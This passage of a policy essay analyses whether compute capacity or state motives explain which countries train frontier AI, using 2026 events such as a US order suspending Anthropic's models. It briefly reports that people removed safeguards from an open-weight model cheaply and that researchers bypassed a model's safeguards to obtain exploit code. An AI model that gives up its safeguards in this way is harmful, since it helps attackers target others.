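Good security is a less convincing reason. In 2024 the research organisation RAND graded protection for weights from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025 to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim it would stop a sophisticated state specifically targeting the company. Zuckerberg used weak security as an argument for publishing weights, saying that rival states could steal closed models anyway.

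### What undetected thefts could hide

Khan's network sold centrifuge technology for more than 15 years before Khan confessed on television in 2004, so the lack of a public case proves little by itself. Suppose each theft has a probability q of becoming public. Then the chance of seeing no case at all after n thefts is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody knows q, the probability that a theft becomes public, for stolen weights. Epoch AI assumed that about 25 per cent of chip smuggling comes to light. If the same were true of weight thefts, the chance that none had become public would be 56 per cent after two thefts and 6 per cent after ten. The public record would therefore make ten thefts unlikely but could not rule out one or two. If only a tenth of thefts became public, even ten would all go unnoticed about a third of the time. Recent thefts are the hardest to rule out, given that Google took a year and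 a half to discover Ding's theft.

The behaviour of Chinese developers provides some indirect evidence that they have not stolen American weights. American companies accuse them of large-scale distillation, which a company that already held the weights would have little reason to pay for. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others also publish their own weights, so an American developer could compare them with its own and would probably recognise a copy. Theft has therefore probably not helped any of the well-known Chinese models reach the frontier. However, an intelligence agency could be running a stolen model in secret, giving its government a capability that neither these comparisons nor benchmarks would detect.

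### How free weights change who acquires a capability

Once a model's weights are published, others can use it without paying to train it, so even an actor with only a slight interest may acquire it. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one that was part of a larger system might take six months. Since it could switch so easily, DoorDash did not want those particular models very much. It used them because they were cheap and good enough, as the supply-side explanation predicts when a barrier falls.

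People who want to cause harm can also adapt a released model instead of training their own. Bot Mutiny reports that somebody spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the rate at which Zhipu's newest open-weight model refused dangerous requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Training a comparable model would cost far more.

The House chairmen cite South Korea as a warning. In a series of breaches that came to light on 30 September 2026, attackers took personal data from Korean banks and other financial companies. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, reported that the breaches affected seven companies and more than 67,000 people. A day later, Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported at least 68,000 people affected. Shinhan Bank accounted for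 about 25,000 of them.

News reports support the central part of the chairmen's account. Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to probe computer systems for weaknesses. Security staff use such tools to test their own defences. The chairmen, citing public reports, add that the tool ran on a DeepSeek model. President Lee Jae Myung was more cautious, saying there were signs that attackers had used AI in at least some of the breaches. CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026) reports that the police have opened a full-scale investigation.

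President Lee also said that AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills". The breaches aren't yet evidence of that, because nobody has identified the attacker. If the attacker was a novice, free software and weights enabled someone to attack who couldn't have done so before. If it was an experienced gang, it may already have had the skill and chosen ARTEX to save time. In that case, the free tool made the attack faster but didn't increase the number of people able to carry it out.

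## Testing demand: why governments want frontier AI

Once a developer has published its model's weights, any government can run a model a few months behind the frontier and pay only for the computers. Some governments still pay for their own models, data centres and chip factories, which access alone can't explain. To test the demand-side explanation, an analyst has to work out what these governments want and what they would give up to get it.

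### Five motives and the evidence for each

Sagan's three motives for building nuclear weapons (security, domestic politics and norms) have counterparts in AI. Economic growth and independence from foreign suppliers are also motives, because people use AI every day and often rent it from abroad.

| Motive | What the government should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence advantage | Pay for secure systems and for uses with no civilian market | Its forces rely on ordinary commercial services |
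| Freedom from a foreign supplier | Accept a dearer or weaker model that nobody abroad can withdraw | It keeps renting a foreign service when it could run a model itself |
| Economic growth | Spread the best and cheapest model, whatever its origin | It accepts a worse model because of its nationality |
| Prestige | Publicise a national model and keep funding it even if few people use it | It quietly licenses foreign technology |
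| Domestic interests | Steer contracts towards local firms | It opens contracts to everyone despite local lobbying |

Speeches are the weakest evidence, because they are easy to make and can serve several motives at once. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that in June 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that any great power will need independent AI for economic and military reasons. The European AI Forum, an industry association, used the same events to demand that Europe give priority to European products. It may well believe that this would make Europe safer, but it would also bring European AI companies more business.

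Budgets are better evidence, if they are funded. On 3 June the European Commission published a "technological sovereignty" package with a target of €422 billion ($490 billion) in investment over ten years. Nolan reports that the Commission had not settled how to finance it. The target covers chips, data centres, cloud services and open-source software as well as AI. Even if Europe raised the full amount, that averages $49 billion a year, about two-fifths of what Meta alone plans to invest in 2026.

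The best evidence is a choice that costs the government something. One way to measure it is the premium that a government pays for having its own model:

premium = extra price + value of the performance it gives up

Suppose an agency could rent a foreign model for €10 million a year but instead pays €25 million a year for a domestic one whose work is worth €5 million less. The premium for the domestic model is €20 million a year, made up of €15 million in extra spending and €5 million in lost work. A desire for capable AI can't explain this premium, because the foreign model was both cheaper and better.

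We can't tell from the premium alone whether the government wanted independence, prestige or business for a local firm. Offering the agency a foreign open-weight model to run on its own computers would help distinguish these motives. That would satisfy a government that only wanted protection from being cut off, but not one that wanted to support a national company.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

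On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

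The government and Anthropic explain the order differently. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to concerns about Fable. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

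On 26 June the Commerce Department partly reversed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) confirms the reversal.

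Washington may not have meant to disadvantage its allies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available.

Foreign governments still had reason to worry about a repeat. The head of the export-control bureau told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order was a letter telling one company that it needed a licence, and a Harvard Law Review essay points out that the law doesn't settle whether a model's reply to a foreigner counts as an export. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called the order a significant step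 towards making such cut-offs normal.

### Whether the releases that followed were responses

Three developers outside the United States soon launched or published systems that seemed to offer an alternative. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe all three as responses to the order and write, "None of this was coincidence." The dates support that claim only for the systems' timing and marketing.

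The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the order. Nobody can train such a model in a day, so Z.ai must have started long before the order. The launch does look hurried, though. The Context found no benchmark results, no downloadable weights and a blog page that would not load (*GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, 2026). Z.ai published the weights on 16 June (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026).

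GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) reports that Z.ai's announcement mentioned cutting-edge models that "suddenly become unavailable". The announcement also said subscribers would get access at 17:21, the same time of day at which Anthropic had received its order. The order very probably affected when and how Z.ai launched the model, but not whether it built one.

On 14 June, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. But it had already presented a family of six free models on 2 April, ten weeks before the order (Rio de Janeiro City Hall, 2026).

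The Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra on 22 June, promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". It had invited people to test the system in April, in *Sakana Fugu*. Fugu is a small model that divides a task among other companies' models, which at launch included Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Sakana AI argues that the system can switch to another provider if one cuts off access, but The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* points out that Fugu would have fewer options if several leading providers restricted access at once. An American order could restrict access to all three companies' models at the same time.

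All three projects therefore predate the order. The marketing by Z.ai and Sakana suggests that sellers expected foreign customers to worry about American control, but it doesn't show how many did.

### Whether demand for alternatives rose

Governments responded by seeking access as well as independence. On 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron led talks between G7 leaders and technology executives about making the best models available through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said safe use of the best models was in everyone's interest. These leaders wanted American AI with fewer conditions.

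France also pursued independence. According to 商傳媒's *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026), a summary of foreign press reports, France planned to speed up its AI strategy and give civil servants a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, cited the order as proof that a country can't rely on foreign partners for critical AI. France's domestic intelligence service had also chosen a French supplier, ChapsVision, to replace the American company Palantir. Switching suppliers takes more commitment than giving a speech, but agencies rarely replace such a supplier within days, so France had probably been planning the switch before the order.

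In the following months, Mistral raised €3 billion, which it called the largest equity funding round ever by a European technology company (LeMagIT, *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »*, 2026). In July, Microsoft committed billions of dollars to Mistral's European computing capacity (Hsiao, *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, 2026). But the press was already reporting Mistral's fundraising talks four days after the order, and negotiations on this scale usually take months. The order may have raised the price or brought in more investors without being the reason for the deals.

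The rise in Z.ai's share price is just as hard to interpret. The shares rose by as much as 42 per cent on 22 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open weight AI rankings*, but investors could have been reacting to GLM-5.2's test results and low price.

Anthropic's decision to cut off everyone created a useful comparison. American customers lost Fable for the same 18 days as foreign ones, but had less reason to fear another order aimed at foreigners. An analyst with sales data could therefore estimate

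effect = (F₂ − F₁) − (A₂ − A₁)

where F is the share of foreign customers' AI spending that goes to non-American models, A is the same share for American customers, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the order. Suppose the foreign share rose from 30 to 42 per cent and the American share from 10 to 15. The effect would be seven percentage points. Subtracting the American change removes most of the effect of the outage itself and of GLM-5.2's arrival, since both groups experienced them. American customers may distrust Chinese models for other reasons, but that would distort the result only if their distrust changed during the same weeks.

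Without such data, the record supports only the conclusion that the order made politicians and investors pay more attention to independence and probably sped up some French plans. None of the responses described here was a new project to train a frontier model, but 18 days was hardly enough time for a government to plan and fund one.

### Why Beijing discouraged H200 purchases

When the United States began licensing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in early 2026, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying it. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the H200 was better than the domestic chips available to these companies, and that Beijing wanted to force demand towards Chinese chipmakers.

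This is hard to explain by supply alone. If a lack of chips is what holds China back, its companies should buy as many as they can once a control is lifted. They clearly wanted foreign compute, since they were renting it abroad and using smuggled chips. Supply-side analysts can reply that the licences came with limits and that companies could still legally rent compute abroad until November, so the H200s may have mattered less than they seemed to. But that doesn't explain why a government would discourage its companies from buying a better chip.

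A strategic-interaction explanation starts from what Beijing expected Washington to do next. Buying H200s would strengthen Chinese models now, but it would also take orders away from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which need customers in order to improve. If Washington later stopped the sales, China would have a weaker chip industry to fall back on. Refusing makes sense if

p × L > A

where A is what the better chips would add now, p is the probability of a later cut-off, and L is how much more a cut-off would hurt if China had bought American chips in the meantime. American chip rules had changed almost every year since 2022, so Beijing had good reason to think p was high. A may also have been shrinking, since GLM-5.2 topped the open-weight rankings on Huawei chips alone, according to Tom's Hardware.

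China's refusal of the better chip suggests that Beijing cares a great deal about being able to train models without foreign inputs, the last of the four degrees of having a capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not sprinting towards human-level AI at any cost, because a country doing so would take the better chip. This goes too far, since a government that expected a long contest might accept slower progress for a few years in order to be stronger later.

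Domestic interests would also explain the refusal, because Huawei gains from a protected market. The refusal was also a smaller sacrifice for the government than for AI companies, which bore most of the burden. Beijing's policy once Chinese chips are as good as American ones should help to separate the two motives. It could then let companies buy whichever chips they prefer if it wanted independence, but it would keep discouraging foreign purchases if it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

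### What national programmes seek

Many "national" models are adapted from models developed in other countries. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, as did the UAE's K2-Think when it was released in 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention both models in arguing that American unreliability pushes countries towards Chinese models, but both were released before the June order.

| Programme | What it involves | Degree it seeks | What foreigners can still withhold |
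|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's national model | Adapting Qwen to Southeast Asian languages | Holding the weights | Better base models in future |
| Rio de Janeiro's open models | Adapting Qwen for free public use | Holding the weights | Better base models in future |
| The UAE's K2-Think | Adapting Qwen at first, then a base model trained in Abu Dhabi | Being able to train an equivalent | Advanced chips |
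| France's tools for civil servants | Buying from Mistral, which trains its own models | Being able to train an equivalent, through a French company | Advanced chips |
| EU sovereignty package | Expanding data centres, cloud services and chipmaking | Being able to train an equivalent, with fewer foreign inputs | Advanced chips, for many years |
| China's chip policy | Steering companies towards domestic chips | Being able to train without foreign inputs | Some chipmaking equipment |

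Economic growth explains Singapore's choice better than prestige does. Earlier versions of its model used American base models from Google and Meta, so the programme seems to pick whatever works best for the region's languages. Singapore also holds the weights, which protects it from a sudden cut-off. But Alibaba could stop publishing new models, or Beijing could stop it from doing so, and Singapore would then have to find another base model or gradually fall behind.

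The UAE wants more than a free model to build on. It already had some ability to train models, as Abu Dhabi's Falcon-40B showed in 2023. The first version of K2-Think was built on Qwen, which was free. For the second version, in early 2026, the university behind K2-Think used its own base model and advertised the result as fully sovereign. The extra money was paid for independence or prestige, though the record doesn't show which mattered more.

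The EU seems reluctant to pay such a premium widely. The Commission aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would require a strong European sovereignty standard. Suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. If so, the Commission wanted more independence than the 10 per cent suggests, but was willing to risk little for it when a powerful ally objected.

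### Capable states that have not trained frontier models

Germany, Japan and Britain are rich, have excellent universities and can buy advanced chips legally, yet none of them has trained a frontier model. Nobody knows whether they could have, so it may be misleading to compare them to the many states that could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to.

Cost is the best-supported explanation. AI Frontiers points out that Meta will invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still has weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI*, Mistral began as a direct competitor to OpenAI, lost ground because it lacked computing power and money, and now specialises in European digital sovereignty.

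However, DeepSeek has shown that following the frontier costs much less than leading it. Germany could probably pay for a model like DeepSeek's, so its decision not to build one is closer to real restraint.

Trusted access may explain some of that restraint. Until June 2026 European customers could rent most of the best American models soon after their release, so their countries could do without their own, much as allies under nuclear protection could do without a bomb. The arrangement was already imperfect, because the EU got access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations. If these countries held back because they trusted American access, the order should lead some of them to start serious training programmes over the next few years, but it should make little difference if they held back because of cost.

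Lack of interest in the very best model also plays a part. AI Frontiers argues that most European businesses don't need Fable, since GPT-5.5 remained available and open models were only months behind. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race, and favoured smaller, more efficient models. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that "Europe is better off without these models" because of their cybersecurity risks. But she also said that Europe can't keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off, so people can strongly want independence without wanting the strongest models.

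A joint project would help show whether cost or lack of interest is keeping governments from building frontier AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. If cost is the main obstacle, several of these governments should be willing to pay a share. If they decline a share they can afford, they probably don't want a frontier model of their own very much.

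### Whether commercial demand makes state motives unimportant

Almost every company and government has some use for cheap, capable AI, so capabilities might spread in much the same way whatever governments want. The growth of Chinese models supports this view. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Price can explain much of this growth. Tom's Hardware reports that in one set of tests the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost an average of $2.40 per task and Fable 5 cost $31, although Fable sometimes scored higher.

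This objection is strong for the first two degrees of having a capability, because companies will rent or download useful models without government encouragement. The objection is weaker for training a national model or building a chip industry, which usually costs more than buying from abroad. Commercial demand explains why Chinese companies wanted American chips, but not why Beijing discouraged them from buying H200s. State motives are therefore a better guide to which countries will pay for independence from foreign suppliers than to which countries use AI.

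Like governments, banks and other regulated companies pay for AI that doesn't put their data under American control, and Hsiao describes Microsoft's deal with Mistral as a response to that demand. To find out how much state motives add to this demand, an analyst could compare what ministries and banks in the same country pay for the same protection against a foreign cut-off.

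## Comparing countries to separate capacity from motive

The United States and China have both high capacity and strong motives, so a test of the two explanations has to include countries that have only one of these. Comparing ten countries can provide such a test, although the result changes easily with how an analyst codes a few cases.

### Compute, researchers and money

The investment and researcher figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics. The data in the compute column are less complete. Epoch AI estimated each country's share of the world's large AI clusters in May 2025, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has about 5 per cent of global AI compute, most of it in the Nordic countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that no major AI cluster is known to be operating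 in South Korea.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2013–25 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $757 billion | 220,520 | About 75 per cent of the world's cluster performance |
| China | $132 billion | Not covered | 15 per cent |
| Britain | $34 billion | 34,370 | Part of Europe's 5 per cent |
| France | $16 billion | 18,820 | Part of Europe's 5 per cent |
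| India | $15 billion | 50,460 | One-gigawatt cluster planned |
| South Korea | $11 billion | 5,960 | No major cluster known to be running |
| Japan | $7 billion | 6,280 | Marginal share |
| UAE | $4.2 billion | 3,090 | Five-gigawatt campus planned |
| Russia | Less than $4.2 billion | No figure | 251 data centres of unknown size |
| Iran | Less than $4.2 billion | No figure | No figure |

Private investment figures leave out most state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private investment the table lists for China. The UAE ranked 15th, but The National notes that its total excludes government-backed money for its largest AI projects. Russia and Iran ranked lower, and their totals may also omit state spending.

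Data centre counts are a poor measure of compute because they ignore size. They would put Britain (523) ahead of China (449), and Russia ahead of Japan (222). Announcements are also a poor guide. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked orders and plans for one recent generation of Nvidia chips and found that just under 5 per cent of the chips were running and about 80 per cent had only been announced. The announcements included South Korea's programme of 260,000 chips, of which the government's own part is at most 50,000, according to the index.

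### Coding the ten countries

No published dataset sorts countries by the four degrees of having a capability, so the coding below is an original illustration of how such a test would work. It uses these definitions:

- A country has high capacity if it has attracted at least $5 billion of private AI investment since 2013 and has at least 5,000 AI authors and inventors. China passes because it publishes more AI research than any other country.
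- It has a strong motive if it faces a serious military rival and has no treaty ally whose frontier models it can use. Rivalry and alliance are the best-supported motives in the nuclear research.
- It trains near the frontier if a company with its headquarters there has, since the start of 2025, released a model no more than six months behind the best in the world.

| Country | High capacity | Main rivals | Treaty ally with frontier models | Can buy American models | Strong motive | Highest degree |
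|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | China | None | Makes them | Yes | Trains near the frontier |
| China | Yes | United States | None | No | Yes | Trains near the frontier |
| Britain | Yes | Russia | United States | Yes | No | Adapts |
| France | Yes | Russia | United States | Yes | No | Adapts |
| Japan | Yes | China, North Korea | United States | Yes | No | Adapts |
| South Korea | Yes | North Korea | United States | Yes | No | Adapts |
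| India | Yes | China, Pakistan | None | Yes | Yes | Adapts |
| UAE | No | Iran | None | Yes | Yes | Adapts |
| Russia | No | Ukraine, NATO | None | No | Yes | Adapts |
| Iran | No | United States, Israel | None | No | Yes | Adapts |

Every country is rated "adapts" or higher because anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. For Iran, this is an assumption. The scale is also crude in the middle, where it groups France and the United Arab Emirates, whose developers train their own base models, with countries that only modify foreign ones.

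No country trains AI models near the frontier without foreign inputs. Even the United States relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, the output of China's Huawei could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

### How well three simple rules do

The capacity rule predicts that a country will reach a degree if it has enough capacity, the motive rule predicts that it will if its motive is strong enough, and the combined rule requires both. What counts as enough capacity or motive depends on the degree. Almost any country has the means and some reason to use or adapt a free model, so all three rules predict that all ten countries will do so. At the last degree, capacity means a complete domestic supply of chips, memory and chipmaking machines, which none of the ten has.

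| Degree | Capacity alone | Motive alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 of 10 right | 10 | 10 |
| Adapts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trains near the frontier | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Trains there without foreign inputs | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Only the third row tests the rules. The capacity rule wrongly predicts that Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India train near the frontier. The motive rule is wrong about India, the UAE, Russia and Iran. The combined rule is wrong only about India, which has many researchers and two nuclear-armed rivals but little compute. In the last row, the capacity rule is right almost by definition, because a country with the whole supply chain would need little else.

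Getting nine of the ten countries right is less impressive than it sounds, because only two of them train near the frontier. A rule predicting that none do would get eight right.

The result also depends on how capacity is measured. If high capacity meant having at least 10 per cent of the world's cluster performance, only the United States and China would qualify, so capacity alone would classify all ten countries correctly and motive would add nothing. But this rule measures what a country has already built, which partly reflects how much its companies wanted to train large models. The $5 billion rule is based on what a country could probably build and, like Hymans's count of states able to make a bomb, includes many that never did.

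### Strong motive, little capacity

Russia, Iran and the UAE are all coded as having a strong motive, and none has trained a model near the frontier. The supply-side explanation predicts this, but the support from Russia and Iran is weak. Having a rival gives a government a reason to want a model, but it doesn't show that the government tried to build one. Without comparable figures for what the two governments spent on training, an analyst can't tell whether they tried and failed or gave it low priority. Russia, for example, may have needed the money for its war in Ukraine.

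Russia and Iran can also download China's open-weight models for free and without a treaty. If those models meet most of their needs, the coding overstates their motive to train their own.

The UAE is a better test because it has plenty of money. It has only 3,090 AI authors and inventors, but that is slightly more per person than France. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it also builds data centres slightly faster than the United States, taking about 22 months from approval to running chips compared with 24, though war in the region could cause delays.

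Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030, more than Stanford HAI's figure of 17 million for the whole world at the end of 2025. But American companies will help operate the campus, and the chips need the US government's approval. Much of the computing power might serve those companies' customers rather than Emirati developers.

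The UAE's capacity therefore depends on another government's decision, which fits a strategic-interaction explanation. If Emirati developers got a large share of the campus and soon came close to the frontier, this would be strong evidence that a lack of compute had held them back.

### Capable countries with access to American models

Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, by contrast, pass the capacity test but are coded as not having trained models near the frontier. This fits the demand-side idea that trusted access to American models removed their need to build their own.

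A threshold of $5 billion over 13 years is low. Britain's total since 2013 is about an eighth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe seem to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. With a threshold of $20 billion, only the United States, China and Britain would have high capacity. The capacity rule would then correctly classify nine of the ten countries instead of five, and the combined rule would correctly classify all ten. Most of the countries that appear to abstain would no longer count as capable.

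Europe's slow construction could also reflect either weak capacity or weak motive. In June 2025, 76 groups told the European Commission that they were interested in building very large computing sites with its support. By December, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. A year after the expressions of interest, construction had not begun. Permits and grid connections take years in much of Europe, which could suggest weak capacity, but a government that badly wanted a cluster could probably speed up the permits.

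Japan and South Korea make a useful pair, because their motives look alike on paper. Both have defence treaties with the United States, both have reason to fear North Korea, and they have similar numbers of AI researchers. Yet Stanford HAI lists five notable South Korean models in 2025, four of them from the electronics group LG, and none from Japan. (Its chart covers only selected places, and a model can be notable without being close to the frontier.)

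South Korea's industry might explain this difference, which neither rivalry nor alliance can. SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, so the country has engineers who know AI hardware and large companies that profit from AI. None of the three rules includes business interests of this kind.

### Recoding Britain and France

How Britain is classified depends on whether Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner, counts as British. Epoch AI's capability data lists the company's Gemini models under both Britain and the United States. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in that data when it was released in November 2025, so by this labelling Britain has helped train a world-leading model. By contrast, Stanford HAI credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 and Britain with only one.

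The right label depends on the question. An analyst studying export controls should probably call Gemini American, because the US government can give orders to Google, while one studying where the necessary skills exist should count the researchers in London.

France's coding depends on the six-month limit. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored 134.1, which Epoch AI's rule treats as equal. The French model was therefore at least six and a half months behind and narrowly misses the limit. It would probably meet a 12-month limit. Mistral Medium 3's score is uncertain, with a plausible range of 125 to 136.

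| Who trains near the frontier | Capacity alone | Motive alone | Both together | "No country does" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 5 of 10 right | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| The same, plus Britain | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| The same, plus France | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| The same, plus both | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Capacity trails motive by one country in the first row and leads it by three in the last. The combined rule starts ahead of capacity but loses that lead. The rows use the same facts and differ only in two reasonable decisions about labels and limits.

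Also recoding France's motive as strong would save the combined rule, but an analyst who does this only after seeing Mistral's results is fitting the theory to the outcome. That holds even though a strong motive is plausible, since French leaders have valued independence from Washington since de Gaulle.

### What the comparison can't separate

Even a rule with no real connection to AI could match two countries by luck. If a rule picks out k of the ten countries, the chance that it includes both of two countries drawn at random is

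(k / 10) × ((k − 1) / 9)

The capacity rule picks seven countries, which gives a 47 per cent chance. The motive rule picks six, for 33 per cent, and the combined rule picks three, for 7 per cent. These figures also hold only if the analyst fixed the rules before looking at the results. Here everybody already knows which two countries lead, and it is hard to choose thresholds without being somewhat influenced by that knowledge.

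Countries that want a technology also build the capacity to develop it, as Sagan pointed out about nuclear programmes. According to Stanford HAI, the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia grew from three in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely because governments coordinated their spending. A study that attributes a country's success to the compute it had in 2025 would miss the earlier decision to build it.

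The American row of the table doesn't separate the government's motives from those of companies, which are different. It codes the United States as having a strong motive because China is its rival. But the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors, most of whom presumably wanted profits, put in 14 times that amount in 2025 alone. The motive rule may therefore be right about the United States for the wrong reason, which would leave China as its only real success.

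Countries also affect one another's outcomes, which violates an assumption of most statistical methods. Chinese developers learn from American models, and American allies can choose not to train frontier models because American companies sell to them. If the United States had no frontier models, Britain and Japan might well have trained their own.

At the lower degrees, open weights give all ten countries the capability, so a yes-or-no coding shows no difference between them, even though the extent of use varies a great deal. Stanford HAI reports that 54 per cent of people in the UAE use generative AI, compared with 28 per cent in the United States, which ranks 24th. Use rises with income per person, but the American figure shows that other factors also matter.

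### A better dataset and design

A stronger study would replace yes or no with a number, namely how many months the best model trained in each country is behind the frontier. It would record that lag every quarter for several dozen countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) offers a starting point. It counts models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is far below the frontier, so more countries have crossed the line, and on different dates. The researchers could then estimate

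lag = country effect + quarter effect + b₁ × capacity + b₂ × motive + b₃ × capacity × motive

with capacity and motive both measured two years earlier, before the training that they are supposed to explain. The country effect absorbs lasting differences, such as language. The quarter effect absorbs anything that reaches everyone at once, such as a new open-weight model. A negative coefficient means a shorter lag. If b₃ is strongly negative while b₁ and b₂ are near zero, each cause works only when the other is present.

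Capacity should mean the compute that a country's own developers can use, wherever the chips are located. The Abu Dhabi campus might then count mostly as American capacity, and chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would count as Chinese.

*Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (Raffel, 2026) suggests a way to measure motive. It compares the size of each country's economy with the computing power of its public clusters, which academics can apply to use. A country far above the trend is making an effort that its wealth doesn't explain. But public clusters are also part of a country's capacity, so the same chips must not be counted in both measures. Research clusters may also reflect a government's interest in science more than its wish for a frontier model.

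Researchers could better identify causes by finding events that change one factor but not the other. Slow grid connections limit compute for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $540 million over its lifetime, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. If two countries wanted AI equally and the one with the longer connection queue fell behind, capacity would be the likely reason. Researchers should compare the queues as they stood before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because governments that want AI have since tried to shorten them.

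The June 2026 order to Anthropic reduced trust in access to American models without changing how many chips anyone owned. Researchers could compare new training programmes in countries that relied heavily on American models with those in equally well-equipped countries that relied on them less. They should record separately when each programme starts and when it nears the frontier, because research on nuclear weapons programmes found different causes for starting and finishing.

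A companion dataset should cover companies. Alibaba, Moonshot and Baidu have the same government and face the same rival and export controls, so none of these factors can explain the differences between them. There are also many more AI companies than countries with frontier models.

The cleanest way to test the two explanations would be to write down predictions now. Epoch AI's 2025 data includes plans for a one-gigawatt cluster in India by 2027, another in France by 2028 with Mistral as a user, and up to three gigawatts in South Korea by 2028. If developers in these countries were held back by a lack of capacity, they should come within six months of the frontier soon after the chips start running, even if American models remain easy to rent. If they lacked motive instead, the clusters should mostly serve customers who want to run existing models.

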